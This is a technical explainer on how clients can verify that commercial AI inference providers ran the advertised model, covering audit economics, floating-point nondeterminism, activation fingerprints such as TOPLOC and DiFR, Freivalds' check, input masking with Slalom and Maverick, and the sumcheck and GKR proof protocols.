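If each provider cheated on 10 percent of jobs, independently of the others, two providers would both cheat on 1 percent of jobs and three would all cheat on 0.1 percent. But providers are often not independent. Two of them could agree to run a 4-bit model and keep the savings. Even without agreeing, they can return identical wrong answers if both quantize the same model with the same free tool and run it on the same software and chips. Arun and colleagues also warn of related faults among providers who use the same data center.

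A client may not know whether it has hired two separate providers. For example, if a client compared answers from two of the resellers that forwarded requests to MiniMax, both answers could have come from MiniMax. The client can make collusion harder by picking the second provider at random after the first has committed to its answer. It can also pay a provider for exposing another's error, which gives each colluder a reason to betray the other.

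### When audits deter cheating

A client can also save money by checking only some of the replies. Suppose it audits a fraction a of them, chosen at random. An audit flags a dishonest reply with probability d and an honest one with probability α. The provider saves g on each dishonest reply and loses F, in fines, refunds and lost business, each time an audit flags a reply.

On average, a dishonest reply earns the provider g − adF, while an honest one costs it aαF in undeserved fines. Cheating is therefore unprofitable if g − adF < −aαF, which rearranges to

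a(d − α)F > g

A provider who secretly runs the 4-bit version of the 70-billion-weight model instead of the 16-bit one saves a chip that costs $3 an hour. At 3,000 tokens per second, the saving is about 0.014 cents per 500-token reply. If the client audits one reply in 1,000, detects 90 percent of the dishonest ones it audits and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones, a fine of 16 cents per flagged reply is enough to make the substitution unprofitable. The same audits can't deter a provider who could earn $1 million by forging a single answer, because the fine would have to exceed $1.1 billion.

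False alarms add up on a busy service. If this client audits 1,000 of a million daily replies, it wrongly flags about ten even when the provider never cheats. If the provider cheated on 5 percent of replies, the client would flag about 55. The client should therefore act on the daily total of flags, not on any single one.

As with benchmarks, a provider who can recognize audits can defeat them. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) examined five methods that test a model with inputs chosen to be especially sensitive to tampering. That sensitivity can help a dishonest provider recognize the tests, and once the provider filtered for them, all five methods lost their advantage over ordinary inputs. A client can avoid this problem by auditing a random sample of its real requests, chosen only after the provider has committed to its replies.

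### Why auditors may stop checking

Audits cost money too. If an audit costs c and finding a dishonest reply earns the auditor a reward R, auditing is profitable only when qdR > c, where q is the share of dishonest replies. With an audit cost of 0.01 cents and a reward of 16 cents, at least one reply in about 1,440 has to be dishonest. Successful audits push the share below that level, so an auditor who works for profit stops checking and cheating becomes profitable again.

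Game theorists call this an inspection game. In its equilibrium the provider cheats just often enough for the auditor to break even, so q = c/(dR). The provider's fine does not appear in this formula, so raising the fine without raising the auditor's reward leaves the amount of cheating unchanged and leads to fewer audits.

Refereed delegation has the same weakness when the second run is voluntary. Optimistic rollups, which process blockchain transactions outside the main chain, accept a result by default and use the referee only if someone reruns the work and objects. One remedy is to plant false results among the real ones and pay auditors for finding them, which keeps q high enough to make checking worthwhile.

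Auditors of AI services would currently find many discrepancies. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. Some of these mismatches may not be fraud, since differences in software can also change a model's outputs.

### Why honest providers get different answers

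Comparing answers works only if honest providers get the same one, and with floating-point arithmetic they often don't. A common 16-bit format, bf16, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. 256 + 1 therefore rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But if the chip adds the two ones first, it gets 256 + 2 = 258.

A graphics chip splits a long sum into parts and adds them in an order that depends on the chip, the number of chips and the kernel (the small program that carries out the operation). The order can also depend on the batch size, so a customer's answer may depend on how many other people are using the server. In models that use only some of their weights for each token, other customers' requests can also affect which weights the model uses.

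Usually the differences are too small to matter. But if two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the program picks, and that changes the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran the same prompt 1,000 times through Qwen-3-235B. The program always picked the highest-scoring token, yet the runs produced 80 different answers.

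Hashing makes the problem worse, because two states that differ only in the last digit of one number have completely different hashes. In a refereed dispute, the search would end at the first harmless rounding difference. The referee would then reject the answer of whichever provider adds numbers in a different order than the referee does.

### Deterministic software

Providers can avoid these disputes by using software that always adds in the same order. Karvonen and colleagues describe kernels that give identical results at any batch size, as long as the model, software and type of chip stay the same. A verifier with the same setup can then rerun the job and require an exact match.

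To get exact matches across different chips, Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum. RepOps computes many entries in parallel but adds the terms of each sum one after another in a fixed order. On an A100 graphics chip, this made inference with the 8-billion-weight Llama model take 98 percent longer, so two providers together use about four times the computing time of one ordinary run. RepOps also required 32-bit numbers, which take twice the memory of the usual 16-bit ones, and worked on only one chip at a time. A more radical solution, used in Solberg's *Sable* (2026), is to run the model entirely in whole numbers.

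### TOPLOC

The alternative is to let providers run their usual software and have the verifier tolerate small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this with a short fingerprint of the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The verifier needs its own copy of the weights, so the method suits cases where the model is open or its owner has given the weights to an auditor.

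1. Once every 32 tokens, the provider takes the vector that comes out of the last layer, which has 4,096 entries in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. It keeps the 128 entries of largest magnitude and their positions. Rounding mostly disturbs small entries, so honest runs agree closely on the large ones.
2. The provider looks for a number m such that the 128 positions all leave different remainders on division by m. It then finds the polynomial of degree at most 127, in modular arithmetic, that gives each entry's value at its position's remainder.
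3. It sends m and the polynomial's 128 coefficients. At two bytes each, they take up 258 bytes, while the full vectors for 32 tokens would take up 262 kilobytes.
4. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model in one pass. This is much faster than generating the answer, because the chip doesn't have to read all the weights again for every token.
5. The verifier finds its own 128 largest entries, evaluates the polynomial at their positions and compares the values. Each floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. In bf16, the verifier rejects the answer if more than 38 exponents differ. Where the exponents match, it also compares the mantissas, and rejects if they differ by more than 10 units on average or if the median difference is more than 8.

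Across different graphics chips and attention software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatches among the 128 exponents. When the provider used a different model, at least 125 mismatched. Even a short hidden instruction to praise tacos in every answer caused at least 67 mismatches. Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed changes, but they chose the thresholds using the same measurements, so the wide gap between 28 and 67 is better evidence than the absence of errors.

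Ong and colleagues expect small changes to the prompt or weights to be much harder to detect, and they found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference. A provider can also generate the answer with a small model, run the large model once on the finished text and send a valid fingerprint. The fingerprint shows only that the large model produces these activations when it reads the text, regardless of how the text was produced.

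### Later fingerprints

Token-DiFR, one of two methods that Karvonen and colleagues propose, closes this gap by checking how the provider chose each token. The provider and verifier share a seed, a number from which both generate the same random values gᵢ, one for each token i in the vocabulary. At temperature T, the provider should pick the token with the largest zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i. The verifier computes the same sums in one pass over the finished answer. If the provider picked a different token, the verifier records how far that token's z falls below the largest. A rounding error can change the pick when two sums are nearly equal, but it rarely produces a large shortfall.

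Honest providers and verifiers picked the same token more than 98 percent of the time. A quantized model also usually picks the same token, so the verifier has to average the shortfalls over many tokens. The other method, Activation-DiFR, needs fewer tokens because it compares compressed activations, but, like TOPLOC, it can't show that the model chose the text. The table shows how many tokens each method needed for nearly perfect detection.

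| Method | Change | Tokens needed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | different model or added instruction | 32 | none observed |
| Token-DiFR | 4-bit weights | 300 | at most 1% |
| Token-DiFR | 8-bit stored keys and values | 1,000–5,000 | at most 1% |
| Activation-DiFR | 4-bit weights | 2 | at most 1% |
| Activation-DiFR | 8-bit stored keys and values | 4–20 | at most 1% |

The results depend on what the verifier accepts as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues counted several types of chip as honest, Token-DiFR's average score could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. For the same model, two common inference programs, both running it as advertised, differed by about as much as 8-bit storage of keys and values did. A client who wants to catch that kind of quantization therefore has to specify the software as well as the model.

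Another weakness of TOPLOC is that it checks only the last layer. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that TOPLOC misses changes that leave the last activations nearly intact, such as noise in early layers or a swapped name in the prompt. Its own method, which commits to activations inside the model, improved detection by 12 percent for added noise and 48 percent for forged prompts, and added less than 1 percent to the running time.

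*IMMACULATE* (2026) deals with choices that a tiny rounding difference can change, such as which 20 tokens have the highest scores. The verifier calculates the smallest total change to its own scores that would produce the provider's list of tokens. Rounding can explain a tiny change, but a large one suggests that the provider ran something else.

### Opening random paths through the model

With all these fingerprints, the verifier has to run the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) lets it check a few small pieces of the computation instead. The model's weights have a public commitment, and the provider uses a hash tree to commit to the trace, the list of all activations from one run. The verifier then picks a random neuron in the output layer. The provider reveals that neuron's activation, the activations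 that feed into it and the weights that connect them, and the verifier checks that these inputs and weights produce the revealed activation. The verifier then picks a random neuron from those that feed into the first and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the model's input.

The path has to reach the input because the input is the one layer the provider can't change. Checking isolated random neurons would work less well, because two models often behave almost identically in their early layers.

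The protocol assumes trace separation, which means that when two models give clearly different outputs for the same input, their traces also differ clearly, except with some small probability ε₁. If the path test misses such a difference in traces with probability at most ε₂, a provider who runs another model and commits to its real trace escapes detection with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂. Nobody has proved trace separation for real networks, so Anchuri and colleagues tested it experimentally.

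They trained two copies of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, one to tell dogs from cats and the other dogs from squirrels. They gave both 3,522 pictures of dogs and followed 50 random paths for each. The average difference along a path never fell below 0.070. They also compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, whose weights differ by only about 5 percent. Over 25 texts, the average difference rose from as low as 0.013 in the first of the model's 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last.

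They then tried to forge traces for the chat model by adjusting its input until it gave the output they wanted. Over about 3.5 million paths, the forged activations always differed from the real ones by at least 0.373. A stronger attack, which swapped the scores of the most and least likely tokens and adjusted activations inside the model, got within 0.031. These distances are measured from the real model's activations, which the verifier never sees, so they are not detection rates. The verifier checks only whether the provider's activations fit together under the committed weights. Anchuri and colleagues leave quantized models, the most likely substitutes, to future work.

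With this protocol, the provider needs 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the trace for Llama-2-7B, while zkLLM, which proves the whole computation cryptographically, took 388 seconds on the same machine. The verifier checks a path in 12 milliseconds, and the proof is about 3.4 megabytes.

Checking random paths is fast but gives weak soundness. If a provider tampers with one neuron in a layer of 4,096, a random path passes through it with probability 1/4,096. To catch the tampering with 95 percent probability, the verifier would need about 12,300 paths. The verifier must also choose the paths at random after the provider has committed. If the provider could derive the path from its own commitment, it could try new commitments until the path missed the altered neuron.

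Weak soundness can be enough for repeated audits. Suppose false alarms are negligible and the client checks one path for every reply, so a = 1 and d = 1/4,096. By the audit inequality, a fine of 57 cents deters a provider who saves 0.014 cents per reply. Changing a single neuron saves the provider nothing, since it must still run the rest of the model. Switching to a cheaper model does save money, but it is much easier to catch because it changes activations throughout the trace.

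Each path also reveals some of the model's weights. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, 4,096 random paths would expose about 63 percent of them. Anchuri and colleagues suggest hiding the values by having the provider prove cryptographically that the checks along the path succeed. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also combines sampling with cryptographic proofs, but it samples whole layers, in models with up to 70 billion weights. It points out that the provider's commitment has to cover how the prompt is prepared and how tokens are picked, as well as the weights, because the provider could otherwise change those steps.

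## Checking and hiding matrix products

Checking a random path through a model takes little computation but can easily miss a small error. Matrix products, which make up almost all of a transformer's arithmetic, can be checked both quickly and reliably. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries in the result is a sum of n products. To check the result, the client can combine the entries at random and check the combination, which takes only a few times n² multiplications.

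### Freivalds' algorithm

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published this check in 1977. Suppose the provider claims that C = AB, where all entries are whole numbers modulo a prime p. The client picks a vector s of n random numbers and tests whether Cs = A(Bs). Computing Bs, A(Bs) and Cs takes n² multiplications each, so the check takes 3n². For n = 4,096, that is about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

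A correct product always passes. If C is wrong, then C − AB has a row d with a nonzero entry dᵢ, and C can pass only if d₁s₁ + … + dₙsₙ = 0. For any choice of the other entries of s, only one value of sᵢ makes this sum zero. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/p, and k checks with independent vectors lower this bound to 1/pᵏ.

For example, take p = 101. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the provider returns 51 in place of 50. The client picks s = (10, 20) and computes:

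- Bs = (170, 230), which is (69, 28) modulo 101
- A(Bs) = (125, 319), which is (24, 16)
- Cs = (630, 1,450), which is (24, 36)

The second entries differ, so the client rejects. The client would have missed this error only if the second entry of s had been 0, which has probability 1/101.

### A matrix times a single vector

Freivalds' check saves a lot of work when a language model reads a prompt, because the model multiplies each weight matrix by the vectors of many tokens at once. When the model generates an answer, it multiplies each n × n matrix W by one new vector x at a time. To check that y = Wx, the client would pick a random vector s and compare sᵀy with (sᵀW)x. But computing sᵀW takes n² multiplications, as many as computing Wx.

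The weights W don't change from one token to the next, so the client can compute v = sᵀW once, keep it, and delete the weights. Each later check compares s·y with v·x, which takes 2n multiplications. For n = 4,096, that is 8,192 instead of nearly 17 million.

Both s and v must stay secret. If W is the matrix A from the example, x = (5, 7) and s = (10, 20), then the correct result y is (19, 43) and v is (70, 100). Both inner products come to 1,050, or 40 modulo 101. A provider who knew s could add an error to y whose inner product with s is zero, such as (2, −1), since 2 × 10 − 1 × 20 = 0. It would return (21, 42), which also gives 1,050 and passes the check. A provider who learned v could usually work out s, because it knows W.

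The client can keep using s as long as the provider doesn't know it. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) points out that reusing s multiplies the probability of accepting a wrong product by at most the number of checks. With a large prime such as 2⁶¹ − 1, that probability stays tiny even after a million checks. But because of the rejection problem that Parno and colleagues described, a client who catches a wrong product should choose a new s, which requires reading all the weights again.

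### Hiding the input

The client can hide x by adding a random vector r to it modulo p. The provider receives x + r and returns W(x + r), which equals Wx + Wr. If the client has computed Wr beforehand, it can subtract Wr to get Wx. In the example, let r = (60, 98). The client sends (65, 4), and the provider returns (73, 9). The client subtracts its stored Wr = (54, 67) to get (19, −58), which is (19, 43) modulo 101. The client can check the provider's work on the masked vector as before.

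A uniformly random mask r hides x perfectly if it is used only once. If the client masks x and x′ with the same r, the provider can subtract one message from the other to get x − x′. At a model's first layer, a token's vector depends only on the token. If the model is open, the provider knows all of these vectors and can search for two tokens whose vectors differ by x − x′. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) therefore excludes reused masks from its security claim. Making new masks by combining a small fixed set of stored ones isn't safe either. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) showed in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that such masks lose their secrecy because they all lie in a small part of the space of possible vectors.

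Each new mask therefore needs its own Wr, which takes as many multiplications as computing Wx directly. Preparing the masks for one token of a model's output takes as much work as producing the token. The client can do this work in advance, for example overnight, but masking doesn't reduce it.

### Cheaper disguises and what they leak

Mikhail Atallah and others had earlier looked for less computationally demanding ways to disguise data in scientific computing. *Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication* (Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson, 2026) describes the approach. To compute AB, the client picks secret invertible matrices P₁, P₂ and P₃ and sends the provider P₁AP₂⁻¹ and P₂BP₃⁻¹. The provider multiplies them and returns P₁ABP₃⁻¹, from which the client recovers AB. If the secret matrices only reorder and rescale rows and columns, the disguise takes on the order of n² multiplications.

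But reordering and rescaling rows and columns doesn't change which entries are zero within them, so the provider learns how many zeros each row and column has. Even multiplying by a general invertible matrix preserves the rank, the number of independent rows. A provider could therefore win the game that defines input privacy by choosing two matrices with different ranks.

Other schemes add a mask of low rank, which is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. With masks of rank 10 and n = 4,096, the client needs about 671 million multiplications to recover the product of the original matrices, about a hundredth of the number needed to multiply them directly. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the original entries are random bits, the provider's chance of guessing any one of them correctly under this masking stays below 50.05 percent.

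Real data is rarely random, though. A provider who guesses the client's matrix can subtract the guess from the message and check whether the difference has rank 10 or less. If only one plausible matrix passes this test, the provider has identified the input. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no mask whose rank is small compared with n can give useful differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one entry of the data hardly changes what the provider sees.

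### Slalom

Slalom combined secret checks with one-time masks to run neural networks. Its client was a program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of the provider's processor designed to stop the provider from reading its memory. The TEE was slow and had only 128 megabytes of protected memory, so Tramèr and Boneh had it send every matrix product to an ordinary graphics chip in the same machine. For each layer, the TEE masked the input, removed the mask from the reply, checked the result and computed the nonlinear step itself. In the image classifier VGG16, the nonlinear steps took only about 1.5 percent of the computing time.

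When Slalom made two checks per layer, a provider had less than one chance in 22 billion of getting a wrong result accepted from a 50-layer network. Precomputing the checks cut the memory that VGG16 needed in the TEE from 550 to 36 megabytes. Compared with running the whole network in the TEE, Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many images per second when it only checked results, and 4 to 11 times as many when it also hid the inputs.

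These figures leave out the time needed to prepare the masks. The baseline was also very slow, since the unprotected graphics chip was more than 50 times as fast as the TEE. Tramèr and Boneh didn't try to hide the weights from the provider.

### Maverick: checks from public data

A Slalom client has to read all the weights whenever it chooses a new s or prepares a new mask. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, September 2026) avoids this for open models by having the client read only a small part of some precomputed data, which can be public.

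Suppose s has only 31 nonzero entries. The client then has to combine just 31 rows of W, but if a single entry of a 4,096-entry result is wrong, it will miss the error more than 99 percent of the time. Merbaum and colleagues solve this with an error-correcting code, which turns the m entries of y into a longer list, for example of 8m numbers. They choose the code so that any change to y, even to a single entry, changes at least half of the longer list. Preprocessing applies the same code to each column of W, which gives a taller matrix Q. A check then has three steps:

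1. The client encodes y.
2. It picks 31 random positions in the encoded list, multiplies the numbers there by random nonzero coefficients and adds them up.
3. It combines the same 31 rows of Q with the same coefficients, multiplies the result by x and accepts if the two totals match.

A wrong y can pass if all 31 positions miss the changes, which has probability at most 1/2³¹, or if the changes cancel, which has probability at most 1/(p − 1). The prime p is about two billion, so one check misses an error with probability just under one in a billion, and the client runs two checks.

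Merbaum and colleagues call the preprocessing transparent because Q contains no secrets. Anyone can compute Q from the public weights, so one party can publish it for all clients, and any client who doubts the published copy can recompute it. The rejection problem doesn't arise if the client picks new positions for every check after the provider has answered.

But for Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, Q takes up 256 gigabytes even with a more compact code, compared with 32 gigabytes for the 8-bit weights. In their main experiments, Merbaum and colleagues had the client prepare its checks in advance, keep only the combined rows and use them for every request. These rows take up 84 megabytes, but the checks must again be kept secret, as in Slalom. A client that keeps Q on disk can choose new checks in about 1.5 seconds, while the standard method of reading all the weights takes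 more than 7 seconds.

The client can also check many products with the same matrix together. It multiplies each input xᵢ and the matching result yᵢ by a secret random number ρᵢ, adds up the scaled inputs and the scaled results separately, and checks whether W times the first sum equals the second. If any result is wrong, the check passes with probability at most 1/p. For products with different matrices, the provider can also combine the rows of Q for the client, and the client can verify that work with another coded check.

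A client willing to show unverified text can check the whole answer at the end. This made generation at most 8 percent faster, because checking a token took only 8.5 milliseconds even on a laptop.

### Masks from learning parity with noise

To hide x efficiently, the client needs a mask r for which Wr is quick to compute. Maverick uses a public matrix G with n rows and many more columns, such as 8n. For each mask, the client picks a new secret vector e and sets r = Ge. When n = 4,096, e has 157 nonzero entries out of 32,768. Since Wr = (WG)e, and anyone can compute WG in advance, the client only needs to combine 157 columns of WG. This takes about 640,000 multiplications instead of nearly 17 million.

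The provider knows G but not e. Under the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption, no feasible computation can tell Ge from a uniformly random vector. The name comes from the equivalent problem of solving a system of linear equations when a few of them contain errors.

The assumption fails for some choices of G. For example, a fast decoding method breaks it for Reed–Solomon codes. Merbaum and colleagues chose a type of code with no known method of this kind, though nobody has proved that none exists. They also found a leak in an earlier attempt to generate Slalom's masks faster by adding up vectors from a public list of fewer than n vectors. Some combinations of coordinates are zero for every vector on such a list, so the masks don't hide those combinations of x's coordinates.

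They timed the method, including both checking and hiding, on a single processor thread:

| n | Multiplying directly | Client's work with Maverick | One-time preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.25 ms | 0.41 ms | 0.28 s |
| 4,096 | 8.24 ms | 1.56 ms | 7.9 s |
| 16,384 | 135 ms | 7.27 ms | 273 s |

Outsourcing a product with the smallest matrix here takes the client more work than computing it directly. With the largest matrix, a client that did the preprocessing itself would have to outsource about 2,100 products before the savings offset the preprocessing.

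### What the client does at every layer

In each layer of Qwen3-32B, the client and provider exchange messages four times. The client quantizes and masks the token's vector, and the provider multiplies it by the query, key and value matrices, stacked into one matrix. The client removes the mask, computes the attention step with the keys and values it has stored for earlier tokens, masks the result, and sends it back for the next product. The feed-forward step takes the other two exchanges.

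With 64 layers and one final product, each token requires 257 exchanges. If each exchange takes 10 milliseconds, a 500-token answer involves more than 21 minutes of waiting. The provider also returns about 19 megabytes per token, which it can't compress because masked numbers look random. Private inference with Maverick is therefore practical only between machines in the same data center.

A client can prepare the masks ahead of time, but storing the Wr vectors for 500 tokens would take up about 9.5 gigabytes. Merbaum and colleagues call storage a key bottleneck of their approach. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a method that needs much less storage, but the client has to use two providers that don't collude. The client can run Llama 2-70B, which takes up 140 gigabytes, with 179 megabytes of local storage.

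A client who only wants to check the answer can avoid the waiting. The provider sees the prompt, runs the whole model and streams the result of every matrix product. The client recomputes the nonlinear steps to get the input to each product, and checks the products as they arrive. The client's rounding must match the provider's exactly, so Merbaum and colleagues built the nonlinear steps entirely from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, always performed in the same order. An international standard specifies how to round the result of each of these operations.

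Using Maverick over a connection of one gigabit per second, a laptop generated about 8 tokens per second with Qwen3-32B, and a desktop with a 16-gigabyte graphics chip generated about 18. This was 81 to 270 times as fast as running the model locally with llama.cpp, but the comparison overstates Maverick's advantage. The 8-bit model didn't fit in either machine's memory, so llama.cpp had to read part of it from disk for every token. A 4-bit version would fit, at 16 gigabytes. If the laptop read its memory at 100 gigabytes per second, it could generate up to about 6 tokens per second by itself, with full privacy.

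Maverick helps more with Llama 4, which has 400 billion weights and can't run on either machine without it. With Maverick, the laptop generated 7 to 15 tokens per second and stored only 3.3 gigabytes, while the desktop generated 24 to 33 tokens per second.

The provider does almost no extra computation, but it has to send 13.8 megabytes for every token of Qwen3-32B. At an assumed price of one cent per gigabyte, that would add $138 to the cost of a million tokens. Under the break-even rule, only the light user with patient records could afford this, and that user also needs privacy.

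### Maverick and MOSAIC

Within a data center, the client can be a trusted graphics chip that passes work to untrusted ones next to it. MOSAIC, which James Hsin-yu Chiang and colleagues developed at about the same time, is designed for this setting. It adds noise to low-rank masks so that the provider can no longer test a guess by checking the rank, but the noise makes the results slightly inexact. Merbaum and colleagues tested both systems with Qwen2.5-72B on NVIDIA H200 chips, using contexts of about 1,000 to 7,000 tokens.

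| | Maverick | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and untrusted chips | 1 + 1 | 1 + 3 |
| Prompt tokens read per second | 645–1,010 | 211–261 |
| Tokens generated per second | 18.4–21.6 | about 1.8 |
| Trusted chip's time per generated token | 19–27 ms | 43 ms |
| Checks the results | yes | no |
| Hides the weights from untrusted chips | no | yes |

Maverick generated tokens 10 to 12 times as fast as MOSAIC, but its times exclude preparing the masks, while MOSAIC's include it. MOSAIC also does the extra work of hiding the weights.

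Maverick's untrusted chip took about 22 milliseconds per token to compute the matrix products. The trusted chip was the same type and could have computed them in about the same time, so outsourcing doesn't speed up an individual request. At best it frees some of the trusted chip's time for other requests.

Quantization reduced accuracy only slightly. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, changed by at most 0.04 percent for the two Qwen models and 0.2 percent for Llama 4.

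### Nonlinear steps and hidden weights

Masking works because W(x + r) = Wx + Wr, but nonlinear functions don't have this property. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with 0. If x = −3 and r = 5, the provider would return ReLU(2) = 2. Subtracting ReLU(5) = 5 gives −3, but the correct answer is 0. So the client has to compute the nonlinear steps itself.

Attention is harder still, because it multiplies queries by keys and both depend on the prompt, which leaves no fixed matrix to preprocess. Maverick leaves attention to the client, whose work grows with the length of the conversation. On the laptop, this work became the bottleneck with prompts of 2,048 tokens or more. Proof systems based on the sumcheck protocol can also cover such steps, but they require much more computation from the provider. For one product with n = 4,096, one such system took 82 seconds, while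 Maverick's check took 0.42 seconds from start to finish.

A client who owns the weights can hide them by masking the matrix as well. *Practical Secure Delegated Linear Algebra with Trapdoored Matrices* (Braverman and Newman, 2025) uses matrices that look random to everyone else but that their maker can multiply quickly using a secret. The client adds such a matrix to W and uploads the sum. Merbaum and colleagues describe a version of Maverick that does this, but every client would have to do its own preprocessing in secret.

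None of these methods protects weights that belong to the provider. To prepare its checks, the client needs either the weights or Q, from which anyone can recover them. The streamed results also reveal the weights, because each one provides a linear equation for every row of the matrix. If a matrix has 4,096 columns, a client who has seen 4,096 independent inputs and their results can solve for every weight in it. Slightly more than eight answers of 500 tokens provide that many.

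## Proofs that any computation was done correctly

The checks based on Freivalds' algorithm cover only matrix products and can't keep the weights secret from the client. General proof systems have neither limit. The provider encodes the whole computation in polynomials modulo a prime p, and the verifier tests these polynomials at a few random points, but the provider has to do extra work, often a great deal.

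### Multilinear extensions

A polynomial is multilinear if it contains no variable to a power higher than one, as in 2 + 3x₁ + x₁x₂. Suppose we have a list of 2ᵛ numbers and label the positions in binary, from 00…0 to 11…1. Exactly one multilinear polynomial in v variables gives the right entry at every label. This is the list's multilinear extension. For a list a of four numbers, it is

ã(x₁, x₂) = a₀₀(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + a₀₁(1 − x₁)x₂ + a₁₀x₁(1 − x₂) + a₁₁x₁x₂

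At each label, three of the four terms are zero. For the list (1, 2, 3, 4), the formula simplifies to 1 + 2x₁ + x₂, which gives the correct value, 3, at the label 10.

The variables can also take values other than 0 and 1, which makes the extension useful. If two long lists differ in a single entry, comparing random entries will probably miss the difference, but their extensions differ at almost every point. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of total degree at most d agree on at most a fraction d/p of all points. The extension of a list of about a billion numbers has 30 variables and degree at most 30. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, a comparison at one random point misses a difference with probability at most about one in 77 quadrillion.

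### The sumcheck protocol

Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to prove the value of a very long sum. Let g be a polynomial in v variables, with degree at most d in each. The provider claims that H is the sum of g over all 2ᵛ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1.

1. The provider sends a polynomial g₁(X) in one variable. It should equal the sum of g over all zeros and ones for x₂ to xᵥ, with X in place of x₁.
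2. The verifier checks that g₁ has degree at most d and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = H. It then sends a random number r₁.
3. The provider sends g₂(X), the same kind of sum with x₁ fixed at r₁ and X in place of x₂. The verifier checks its degree and that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = g₁(r₁), and sends a random r₂.
4. They continue in this way until every variable has a random value.
5. The verifier computes g(r₁, …, rᵥ) itself and accepts if it equals gᵥ(rᵥ).

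If H is false, the provider can't send the true g₁, because its two values would add up to the true sum, not H. The false g₁ agrees with the true one at no more than d points, so r₁ is one of them with probability at most d/p. Otherwise the provider begins the next round with another false claim, about a sum half as long. After v rounds the claim concerns a single value, which the verifier computes. The verifier therefore accepts a false sum with probability at most vd/p.

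For example, take p = 101 and let the provider compute the inner product of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8). The extensions of these lists are 1 + 2x₁ + x₂ and 5 + 2x₁ + x₂, and g is their product. The correct answer is 5 + 12 + 21 + 32 = 70, but a cheating provider claims 78. The verifier picks r₁ = 10 and r₂ = 40.

| | Honest provider | Cheating provider |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 70 | 78 |
| g₁(X) | 17 + 28X + 8X² | 23 + 23X + 9X² |
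| g₁(0) + g₁(1) | 17 + 53 = 70 | 23 + 55 = 78 |
| g₁(10) | 87 | 42 |
| g₂(X) | 20 + 46X + X² | 20 + X + X² |
| g₂(0) + g₂(1) | 20 + 67 = 87 | 20 + 22 = 42 |
| g₂(40) | 26 | 44 |
| g(10, 40), from the verifier | 26 | 26 |

The cheating provider passes every check except the last, where 44 should have been 26. It would have escaped detection if r₁ had been 2 or 3, where its g₁ equals the true g₁, or if r₂ had been 0. The chance of this is about 3 percent, below the bound of 4/101.

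The verifier saves no work here, because evaluating the two extensions takes as long as computing the inner product. It saves work when the sum has many more terms than the input has numbers. ZKProof (2020) gives the example of counting triangles in a network, where a triangle is three points that are all connected to each other. If A is the table of connections, the sum of Ã(x, y)·Ã(y, z)·Ã(x, z) over all labels x, y and z is six times the number of triangles. With 1,024 points, the sum has about a billion terms. The verifier receives three numbers in each of 30 rounds and evaluates Ã three times, which takes work proportional to the table's size, about a million entries.

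### From one sum to a whole circuit

In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum used sumcheck to verify entire computations. Their protocol, GKR, appears in full in *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017). It applies to an arithmetic circuit, a network of gates that each add or multiply two numbers modulo p. The gates form layers, numbered from the output (layer 1) to the input, and each gate takes its inputs from the next layer.

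Let Ṽᵢ be the multilinear extension of the list of gate values in layer i. In a simplified form of the protocol, the equation that connects two layers is

Ṽᵢ(z) = Σ [addᵢ(z, a, b)·(Ṽᵢ₊₁(a) + Ṽᵢ₊₁(b)) + multᵢ(z, a, b)·Ṽᵢ₊₁(a)·Ṽᵢ₊₁(b)]

where the sum runs over all pairs of gates a and b in layer i + 1. The polynomials addᵢ and multᵢ describe the wiring. When z is the label of a gate, addᵢ(z, a, b) is 1 if that gate adds the values of a and b, and 0 otherwise. The protocol works through the circuit as follows:

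1. The provider sends the output. The verifier evaluates its extension at a random point z, which turns the output into a claim about the single value Ṽ₁(z).
2. They run sumcheck on the equation. For its last step, the verifier needs Ṽ₂ at two random points. It can't compute these values without running the circuit, so the provider states them.
3. The provider also sends a polynomial in one variable that gives Ṽ₂ along the line through the two points. The verifier checks that it matches both stated values and picks a random point on the line. This leaves one claim about one value of Ṽ₂.
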